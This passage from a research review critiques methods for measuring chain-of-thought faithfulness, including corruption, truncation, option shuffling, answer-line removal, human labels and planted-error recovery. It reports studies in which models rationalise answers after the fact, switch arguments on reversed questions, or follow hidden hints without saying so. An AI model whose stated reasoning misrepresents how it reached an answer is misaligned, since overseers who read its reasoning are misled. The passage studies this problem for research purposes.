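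A more important problem is that Lanham and colleagues report no control condition in which the model rewrote the rest of the chain after an *unedited* sentence. The model wrote its continuations with random sampling, so some of the changed answers would have changed anyway, and the number probably differs a lot between tasks. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives examples from a mathematics competition in which a model keeps the first 75% of a solution and regenerates the rest. A correct solution tends to lead back to the same answer, while a wrong one may lead to a different wrong answer. This may matter on AQuA, where 57% of the original answers were wrong.

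High accuracy limits this effect on the easy tasks. Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so on ARC Easy, where 4% of answers are wrong, regenerating from an intact sentence could change at most about 8% of them. That would be enough to account for the whole score of 0.07. On AQuA, accuracy is too low to set a useful limit, and nobody can say how much of the 0.52 comes from the inserted mistakes.

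The closest thing to a control is in an appendix, where the model continued from reworded sentences instead of mistaken ones, and a baseline shows how often two independent chains agree by chance. But the rewording changed every sentence up to a given point, whereas a mistake changed only one, and Lanham and colleagues did not subtract either the rewording result or the baseline from the mistake scores.

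The truncation results still support part of the case. That test involves no new reasoning, so resampling cannot have produced the gap between 0.44 on AQuA and 0.02 on ARC Easy. The mistake scores are 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the truncation scores on every task, and the difference could come from the mistakes, resampling or both.

### Shifts beneath an unchanged answer

To detect the influence that a strong default answer hides, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's confidence. Their score uses logits, the raw numbers a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one) before converting them into probabilities. The margin, M, is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) is the percentage by which corruption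 reduces the margin:

NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

In the bakery problem, suppose corruption lowers the probability of 5 from 90% to 60%, with 6 taking the rest. The margin, which here is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, falls from 2.197 to 0.405, so NLDD is 82. A score of 100 means that the right answer has lost its whole lead, and a score above 100 means that another answer has overtaken it. (Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.)

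The experiment covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 problems per task, and used only problems that the model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, the average NLDD was about 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, DeepSeek scored 84, Llama 21 and Gemma −52. Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right, and corrupting its chain made it more confident in the right answer.

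Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative score as a sign that its reasoning is an after-the-fact rationalisation with no causal role. That seems wrong under the causal argument, because an answer that did not depend on the chain would score about 0. Gemma's score of −52 means that the edits changed its confidence considerably, though not in the expected direction.

The method also has a confound. Ye and colleagues delete everything after the corrupted step and read off the answer immediately, so part of the fall in confidence may come from the missing steps rather than the error. They acknowledge that a small fall is also ambiguous, because it might mean that the model did not use the corrupted step or that the earlier steps had already determined the answer.

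### Harder tasks, more followed errors

When Jia and Mu let the same Gemma model keep writing after the corrupted step, it followed only 3.9% of the errors on GSM8K, even though its margin fell by 61% in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The results also differ on which steps matter. Ye and colleagues found the largest effect late in the chain, mostly 70–85% of the way through. Jia and Mu found that models followed 33.5% of the errors planted a quarter of the way in and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way in, partly because an early error has more steps left to affect.

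Jia and Mu mainly found that models follow more errors on harder tasks. Gemma's rate of following errors rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 22.3% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the uncorrupted problems fell from 86.5% to 74.8% and 57.9%. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and planted misleading sentences in the other tasks, so they also ran the missing combinations of error type and task, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

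| Share of errors followed | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The rate is higher on the harder task in both rows. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. These shares understate the importance of the type of edit, which changed the rate by 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic. Difficulty was also only a ranking of four groups of tasks, so its share includes the effects of any other differences between the groups. Comparisons within MMLU are better evidence, because every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of edit. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

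Human annotators confirmed the order of the three datasets but not the size of the gaps. Some of the "wrong" answers on BIG-Bench Hard were right answers that the scoring program had misread. In a small random sample from that dataset, the annotators counted 6 followed errors out of 25, while the program counted 11. The multistep arithmetic problems have numerical answers, which the program cannot misread in this way.

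Jia and Mu had the model choose the most likely token at every point, so continuing from an unedited step should simply reproduce the original chain. This removes the chance variation that complicates the Anthropic results. A harmless edit is still needed as a control, and they do not report using one. Any rewording can change how a model continues, and a model that can barely solve a problem is more likely to go wrong as a result. Some of the rise with difficulty could therefore be general fragility. But continuations that followed a planted error reused more of its text than those that ignored it. On GSM8K, they repeated 38% of its distinctive tokens, compared with 27% for those that ignored it.

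Difficulty doesn't fully explain how often models follow errors either. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as Gemma, with higher rates throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, followed only 5.1% of errors on GSM8K, even though it solved 38.5% of the problems. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own work.

### When a model does not need its reasoning

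Critics object that corruption scores are confounded, and a later replication of the Anthropic work linked the scores to accuracy and to preferences for particular answer letters. The best reply is that the link with accuracy is real and not an artefact. A model that can answer from the question alone has little need for a chain of thought, so reliance should fall as tasks get easier. Adjusting the scores for accuracy would then remove real differences in reliance along with any bias.

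Lanham and colleagues found evidence for this without using answer letters. They gave models of several sizes addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers and had them write out the result. The chain changed the answer less often on easier problems, and less often for larger models on the same problems. This shows that the models needed the chain less, which is not quite the same as relying on it less. Cox and colleagues tested small models that mostly did not need their chains but often followed misleading ones.

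Evidence from inside the models also supports the reply. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B while the models were still reasoning. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the chain could, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the models seemed to be working the answer out. Stopping the chain once the probe's prediction reached high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

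Results from forecasting are similar. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model forced to answer without a chain gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and the small gain in accuracy from reasoning came mainly on questions that were hard but answerable. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports probes that detect the point at which a model's answer becomes fixed, with detection rates above 90% in most settings. This is weaker support because the probes were trained on labels from truncation tests. Their success shows that activations predict the result of a truncation test, but does not show that the test measures reliance correctly.

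Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, directly compared internal signals with a corruption test. They looked for steps written after the model's internal preference for an answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So at least some answers stay unchanged because the model was not using the corrupted text.

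Another result from Li and colleagues fits the reply less well. Across 35 pairings of model and benchmark, the more a chain helped, the less the written reasoning tended to keep pace with the internal answer. The correlation was moderate (*r* = −0.42), and a single planning benchmark accounts for much of it. One might expect the opposite if models use their chains most on problems they could not otherwise solve.

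Even if reliance falls on easy tasks, corruption scores cannot measure the drop, because errors in easy tasks may also be easier to repair. The earlier formula, in which the answer changes with probability *r* × (1 − *s*), fits Gemma's rates of 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic in more than one way. If the model never repaired an error, these rates would equal its reliance on the chain. If it always relied on the chain, it would have to repair 96.1% of the errors on GSM8K and 35.5% on multistep arithmetic.

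## The case that answer preference, correctness and answer placement drive the scores

A planted error can leave the answer unchanged for reasons unrelated to repair or reliance, such as the model favouring a particular letter or having a strong default answer. Scores also depend on how many answers were initially correct and on where the chain states its conclusion. Researchers still use raw scores. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains more faithful, measures success partly by replacing the chain with ellipses and counting how many of 500 answers change. The paper treats a higher count as better, but a model that guessed at random on four-option questions would change 75% of its answers.

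### Favourite letters

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) tested whether one of the Anthropic findings held for other models. To save compute, Lanham and colleagues had compared models of different sizes using a substitute for corruption, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. This share predicted their truncation and added-mistakes results well, and they took a high share as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The share fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and rose again for larger ones.

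Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). The smallest Pythia model looked extremely unfaithful by this measure, because it gave the same answer 99.6% of the time on AQuA. Its accuracy was about 25% either way.

Its results on TruthfulQA help explain this. In the benchmark's original layout, the right answer is always A, and the model scored 100% without a chain of thought. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%, because it had been choosing A whatever the question was. A model like this will keep its answer through almost any change to its reasoning, because the reasoning doesn't affect which letter it picks.

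A letter preference can also make a model look faithful. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters chose A on 10% of the TruthfulQA questions without a chain and on 61% with one, and it gave the same answer both times on only 14% of the questions. On AQuA the figure was 7%, although random guessing among five options would give 20%. Asking for a chain seems to have changed which letter the model favoured. The changed answers count as heavy reliance on the chain, even though the model's accuracy on AQuA was no better than chance.

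To correct for letter preferences, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options the second time, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided one share by the other:

normalised score = share of answers unchanged by the chain / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

After this correction, the smallest Pythia models no longer stood out, but the score followed accuracy closely. R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of using the rate of answer changes to measure faithfulness at all.

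### What the correction adds

Some of that link with accuracy comes from the correction itself. The calculation below is not in the paper by Bentham and colleagues and seems to be unpublished.

Suppose each question has *k* options and every shuffled order is equally likely. A model that always picks the same letter scores 1/1 = 1. A model that guesses at random also scores 1, because it keeps its answer 1/*k* of the time and its letter 1/*k* of the time. A model that recognises the right option wherever it appears picks the same letter only when the shuffle leaves that option in place, which happens with probability 1/*k*. If this model gives the same answer with and without a chain, it scores *k*.

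The table shows four imaginary models whose answers don't depend on their chains. Each model can solve some of the four-option questions and picks A on the rest.

| Questions the model knows | Accuracy | Answers unchanged by the chain | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 85% | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
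| All | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

The models are equally unfaithful, and the raw score correctly gives them all 100%. The normalised score makes the most accurate model look four times as unfaithful as the least accurate. Dividing by the share of unchanged letters never lowers a score, because that share cannot exceed 1. The small models look better after the correction only because the capable models' scores go up.

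Real models show the pattern that would cause this. When Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options, larger models were more likely to keep the same answer and less likely to keep the same letter. The divisor therefore tends to shrink as accuracy rises.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the link with accuracy also appears without any division. In an appendix, Bentham and colleagues put the options in one order when the model answered directly and in another when it wrote a chain, then counted how often it chose the same option. The R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862. Some of their results for ARC Challenge follow.

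| Model | Accuracy with chain | Same answer, same order | Same answer, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 26% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

(The accuracies are from the runs with different orders.)

Changing the order of the options removes nearly all of the small Pythia model's apparent unfaithfulness. The remaining scores in the last column are almost the same as accuracy. This is partly unavoidable, since two right answers to the same question must match. On ARC Easy, with the options in the same order, Llama 2 70B was right 93% of the time without a chain of thought and 91% with one, so it had to give the same answer both times on at least 84% of the questions, whatever role its reasoning played.

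Defenders of the score can reply that a capable model needs its chain less, but a model can still use a chain that it does not need. Bentham and colleagues suggest that larger models may hold in their parameters the information that a smaller model has to write out. In their conference slides, they leave open whether larger models are less faithful or whether current methods cannot find evidence of their faithfulness.

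Letter preferences probably matter little for the main Anthropic results, because the main model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored far above chance on most tasks. The exception is AQuA, where it got 28% right without a chain of thought, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### Strong default answers

A default answer is a bigger problem for a capable model, and the Anthropic results are consistent with a large effect. In the averages that Lanham and colleagues published for their eight tasks, accuracy without a chain of thought has a correlation of −0.95 with the added-mistakes score and −0.94 with the truncation score. Leaving out AQuA, the most extreme task, barely changes the first correlation.

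The scores follow the model's accuracy without a chain much more closely than the accuracy it gains by writing one. The correlation between this gain and the added-mistakes score is 0.69 over all eight tasks but −0.18 without AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also noticed the weak link with accuracy gains, and suggested that a model with limited ability to do a task unaided may rely more on its chain.

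Eight task averages are not enough to tell whether that explanation is right. Accuracy without a chain has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy with a chain, which also has a correlation of −0.89 with the added-mistakes score. Low accuracy could raise the score because the model relies on its chain, or because wrong answers are more likely to change when the model rewrites its reasoning. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, AQuA and LogiQA, which have the two highest scores, both require explicit logical steps.

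Task averages also don't show what happens on individual questions. Within each task, the model might change its answer equally often on questions it could and could not answer alone. The correlation between tasks would still appear if planted errors were harder to repair in algebra problems than in grade-school science. A better test compares questions within the same task.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability a model gave each option when it answered directly, and treated a default answer as strong when most of the probability was on one option. They had one model, the reader, answer using a chain that another model wrote. They kept only questions where the reader's default answer differed from the chain's conclusion and the chain contained enough information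 to support that conclusion. The table shows how often the reader adopted the chain's conclusion.

| Task | Writer | Reader | Strong default | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

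In every row, the reader was least likely to follow the chain when its default answer was strong. The differences between strong and weak defaults range from about 15 to 32 percentage points. This is more direct evidence than the correlation across tasks, because the benchmark and the pair of models are the same within each row.

But a model that resists a chain may be showing good error sensitivity rather than bias, if it does so because it recognizes a mistake. The chains in this experiment could be right or wrong, and a model's strong default answers are likely to be right more often than its weak ones. The table combines cases where the model rejected a bad chain with cases where it rejected sound reasoning. Splitting each row by whether the chain reached the right answer would help to separate them.

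Default answers also affect what a model writes. When Mistral-7B had a strong default on CommonsenseQA, it wrote shorter chains, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options and more often argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In corruption tests that let the model continue after the planted error, the default answer can therefore influence the new steps as well as the final choice, and the continuation may return to the original answer without the model detecting the error.

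Wan and colleagues also found that two supposed signs of unfaithfulness occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain when their defaults were strong, but more often gave an answer that contradicted their chain when their defaults were weak. If both were symptoms of the same problem, one would expect them to appear together. A score based on unchanged answers would miss many of the cases where the written reasoning and the answer disagree.

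### Yes to both questions

Models can show answer bias even when no one has tampered with their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200. In one pair of chains of thought, it answered the first question by comparing hemispheres, but for the second it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

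The full set had 4,834 pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points across all questions on the same comparison, such as which of two books is longer. And it had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

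GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had only two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. These are older models, and the rates are low, but the criteria were strict. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected more answers for eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met them.

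The third condition guarantees that every counted pair agrees with the model's leaning, so the rates alone do not establish that the leaning caused the wrong answers. Reversing a question might instead lead the model to recall different facts. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the models cited inconsistent facts without switching arguments, which fits either explanation. In a median of 18%, they used the same facts but reasoned differently, which different recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the bias from the models' activations before the reasoning began.

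Reversed questions would be a useful control in corruption tests on yes-or-no tasks. Suppose a model tends to answer no. If a researcher plants an error that supports yes, the model may appear to ignore it. If the researcher reverses the question, the corresponding error supports no, and the same model may appear to follow it. Using both versions in equal numbers would keep this bias from favouring one result overall, and comparing them would show how large the bias is.

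Unlike the scores from Bentham and colleagues, the rates in this experiment do not simply follow accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and an earlier Sonnet model were about equally accurate on the questions, but their rates were 1.84% and 0.45%. A behavioural measure of faithfulness therefore need not simply reflect accuracy.

### Copying the last line

Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 5". If a researcher corrupts that line along with the reasoning, the model can give a wrong answer just by copying the line. Garcia tested how much this matters by corrupting the first, middle or last third of complete solutions to GSM8K problems before showing them to models. The corruption raised numbers by one and swapped operations, such as plus for minus.

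With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. Most of this drop depended on the final answer line, so it isn't good evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end. When Garcia removed that line and kept the rest of the solution, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 percentage points instead of 76.

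That ratio is uncertain because it depends on a very small remaining effect. Without the answer line, the corruption made 18 of 300 answers wrong and 6 right, which is compatible with a true drop of about 1 to 7 points. The ratio could therefore be as low as 10 or as high as 90. The p-value of 0.022 that Garcia gives alongside it tests whether the remaining 4-point drop is real, not whether the drop shrank from 76 points, which is clear without a significance test.

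Removing the answer line can also have side effects. In some versions Garcia replaced it with a filler sentence, and "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." led Qwen 2.5-7B to give the answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. A more neutral filler still cut the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that the model got right both with and without the answer line. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy on these problems by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it. These problems are a selected group, but the result agrees with the one for the smaller model.

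Another experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line dominates, and when it is correct, the reasoning makes almost no difference. But when the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for Qwen 2.5-3B and 31 for Qwen3-8B. Models that only copied the last line would have gained nothing. They also seem unlikely to have solved the problems again from the question, because when not shown a solution, Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% right and Qwen3-8B got at most 1%. The table is evidence that the models used the intermediate steps, at least when something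 contradicted them.

The effect of a wrong answer depends on where it appears. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer on 59% of the problems when it came at the end of the solution, but on 2% when it appeared in a header before the question. Wording seems to matter too. The same model followed the wrong answer every time when the final line was more forceful, although that test used a different set of problems.

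Larger models followed a wrong answer line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Qwen3-14B still did so on 48% of problems, which suggests size is not the only factor. Garcia tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be small or absent in the most capable current systems.

These experiments concern how models read a finished solution. When the models wrote their own solutions, they seemed to work out the answers gradually. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step and asked for the answer. After one step, it could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right.

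The confound therefore affects some corruption tests more than others. In the added-mistakes test from Lanham and colleagues, the model wrote a new ending, so it had no old answer line to copy. Their truncation test is more affected because the example chains they print end with a sentence naming the correct choice. Cutting that sentence removes the stated answer along with any reasoning in it. On AQuA, the model seldom gave its original answer until it had seen the last two steps. Some of that late increase in matching answers could come from reading the stated answer.

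Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies:

- Test the model on the question alone, and interpret the results only if the chain significantly improves accuracy.
- Record where each chain states its final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also recommends repeating the test without the answer line. These precautions are sensible and take little extra work. Requiring that the chain significantly improve accuracy needs some care, though, because significance depends on the number of problems. On a set of 60 hard problems, a chain raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 8% to 18%, which was not significant. The requirement would also exclude many of the easy tasks on which researchers most disagree about what an unchanged answer means. None of the controls can distinguish a model that ignored an error from one that repaired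 it.

### Wrong answers and human labels

Another way to assess a faithfulness score is to compare it with human judgements of the same chains. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

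Correct answers and faithful chains often went together, but far from always.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 52% of the chains with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. A method that only identified wrong answers would therefore seem partly able to detect unfaithful reasoning.

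In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) measured how well answer correctness alone predicts the experts' labels. In the released data, which has more chains than the original paper counted, 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer, and correctness alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.696. (The counts in the table above imply a weaker link, with an AUC of about 0.64.) None of the automatic scores they tested did better than 0.696. The only method that did was asking another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each chain, which gave an AUC of 0.771 on the same chains.

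Angdembay and colleagues then analysed correct and wrong answers separately, so that correctness could no longer help the scores predict the labels. For correct answers, three of the automatic scores had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although two of them predicted the labels only with their meaning reversed. For wrong answers, none of the scores was distinguishable from chance, but the researchers can't rule out a modest effect because the uncertainty range for one score reached 0.598. On the full set of chains, the language-model judge's AUC fell from 0.830 for correct answers to 0.679 for wrong ones.

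If a score partly reflects correctness, a model that gets more questions wrong can look less faithful than another model even if its chains are just as faithful, both when its answers are right and when they are wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for right and wrong answers separately.

One of the scores closely resembles a corruption test. It removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer, so a chain scores high if the answer depends on many of its steps. Under the causal argument, faithful chains should score higher, but the AUC was 0.349, so the score tended to rank unfaithful chains above faithful ones. For correct answers, the AUC was 0.333.

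Angdembay and colleagues think that a model that really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its chain gets a low score. A model that built its chain around a fixed conclusion may be less able to recover. On this view, the score measures how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text explains the answer.

The experts' labels may not be the better guide. The experts saw only the text, not the process that produced the answer. They looked for signs that a model had justified an answer after the fact, but also for gaps and irrelevant steps, and skipped steps were the most common sign. A chain with a gap may still be an accurate record of sloppy reasoning. Sloppy reasoning also produces more wrong answers, which could explain much of the link between correctness and the labels. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have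 known which answers were right. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which uses Lanham and colleagues' tests as existing measures of faithfulness, concedes that all such measures are proxies because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning.

To avoid depending on human labels, Angdembay and colleagues also created unfaithful chains. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its chain, they labelled the chain unfaithful. The step-removal score again tended to rank unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones, with AUCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

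However, the faithful chains in this comparison came from problems the models had solved without a hint. Those problems were probably easier, so the models could recover more easily from a missing step. Angdembay and colleagues accept that low scores were to be expected. A fairer comparison would use faithful chains from problems the models can solve only by writing out their reasoning.

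## Whether recovering from an injected error shows that it was detected

Phan and colleagues argue that reasoning models often detect planted errors and correct for them silently, and call this a hidden critique ability. But a model could also recover without detecting the error, by remembering the answer or solving the problem again.

Reasoning models first write a long stretch of thinking, then a final answer that usually includes its own explanation. Phan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution and stopped right after a wrong calculation. The researchers put this text at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue. They then checked the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately.

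On GSM8K, the R1 models recovered silently on 55% to 77% of the problems, meaning that they ended their thinking with a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer. They corrected the error in their thinking in under 6% of cases. On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, they recovered silently on 41% to 58%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its thinking much more often, on roughly 40% of the GSM8K problems and 78% of the MATH500 problems, and recovered silently on 20% and 6%.

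*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate tasks. Phan and colleagues measured only the result of correction here, and inferred detection from it.

Their main example, the word problem with the planted "3+4=6", gives reason to doubt that inference. The problem asks how much Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs. In its final answer, the 32-billion-parameter model solves the whole problem again, adding 3 and 4 to get 7. Its final answer without the planted error has almost the same layout and adds the same two numbers. The model apparently reworks this problem in its answer whether or not its thinking contains a mistake. A model that does this could replace a wrong sum with a right one without ever comparing the two.

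### Remembering and solving again

Phan and colleagues ran several variants to exclude the rival explanations. The table shows how often each model recovered silently on GSM8K.

| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Told to use its thinking | Thinking stopped at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 12% | 81% |
| R1, 8B | 55% | 69% | 41% | 32% | 67% |
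| R1, 14B | 77% | 71% | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| R1, 32B | 74% | 72% | 67% | 63% | 80% |

The rewritten problems test whether models recover by recalling memorised answers. GPT-5 changed the names, numbers and setting of each problem but kept the steps of the solution. For example, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges. No model could have memorised the new answers, yet recovery stayed common, which is convincing evidence that memorised answers are not the main cause of recovery. The models could still have recovered by solving the problem again, which may even be easier for a model that has seen many problems with the same structure.

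To rule out the possibility that the model recovered by solving the problem again, the researchers masked the question before the model wrote its final answer, leaving only the corrupted thinking. But in the example they print, the thinking repeats every number needed to solve the problem again: 16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and $2 per egg. The control does rule out a narrower explanation, that every recovery depends on ignoring the thinking and returning to the question. Recovery fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the question was masked, so some of the original recoveries probably depended on it.

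The hidden-question test used the public GSM8K problems, and the thinking still mentioned Janet and her eggs, so a model might have recognised the problem. Hiding the question on the rewritten problems would also rule out this kind of recognition.

In another variant, the researchers made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above,", which encourages the model to use its thinking but cannot force it to. In the printed example, the model wrote those words and then contradicted its thinking by adding 3 and 4 to get 7. Recovery fell by 8 to 24 points, but Phan and colleagues emphasise that recovery persisted, especially in the larger models. The drop could mean that the models had previously ignored the thinking in some answers, or that the phrase raised their threshold for contradicting it, which would be a change in criterion.

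Recovery was highest when the researchers ended the thinking immediately after the wrong calculation. They read this as even stronger self-correction, but it could be explained at least as well by the model solving the problem again. The thinking contained no conclusion to copy, so the model had to do most of the problem in its answer. The variants do not include a useful baseline, which is the same model with an empty thinking section. If the 32-billion-parameter model also scored about 80% with no thinking, the planted error would have made no difference to its accuracy, and there would be no reason to assume that the model had detected it.

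Separate experiments support the idea that these models reason afresh in their answers. Xiong and colleagues tested the same three R1 models on GPQA-Diamond by adding an unsupported new conclusion to the end of finished thinking. They then either let the model explain its answer as usual or forced it to answer immediately. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models adopted the new conclusion 41%, 24% and 17% of the time when they could explain, and 72%, 47% and 40% of the time when they could not. The extra reasoning in the answer led the models away from the altered conclusion in many cases. On an easier set of factual questions, forcing an immediate answer produced no such increase in the two larger models, so whether models reason afresh in their answers may depend on the task.

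Forcing a model to answer the corrupted GSM8K problems immediately would be informative, but if it no longer recovered, that would not prove it had failed to detect the error. A model might detect that 3 + 4 is not 6 and still need several written steps to work out the correct total.

### Models rarely recover from their own errors

Phan and colleagues found that recovery almost disappeared when no error was injected. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model combined wrong thinking with a right answer in 1.9% of ordinary GSM8K runs, and every other figure was below 1%. The researchers conclude that the models do not use their critique ability without an injected error.

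Those percentages are shares of all runs, most of which had no error to recover from. The 8-billion-parameter model's thinking was wrong in 17.5% of its runs, so it recovered in about 11% of those. For the other models and MATH500, the figures range from 0% to 9%. The gap between 11% and at least 55% is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 1.9% and 55%.

A model can recover from planted errors more often than from its own without detecting either, if it solves the problem again. Suppose a model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the other 20%. If it ignores its thinking and starts over in its answer, it will recover from 80% of the errors planted across all the problems, but from none of its own, because those occur only on problems it can't solve. A model that detects errors could show the same gap, since it may not know enough to recognise a mistake on a problem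 that is too hard for it.

Some researchers, including Tsui, prefer planted errors because a model that fails to correct its own mistake might lack the knowledge to do so, whereas a planted error can be one the model has shown it knows how to correct. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Success with planted errors can therefore show that a model is able to correct errors, but it is little evidence of how often that ability helps with real mistakes.

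Planted arithmetic errors may also differ from the errors models usually make on their own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 flawed solutions that GPT-4 produced with no planted errors, and only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through the reasoning, as their planted errors were meant to.

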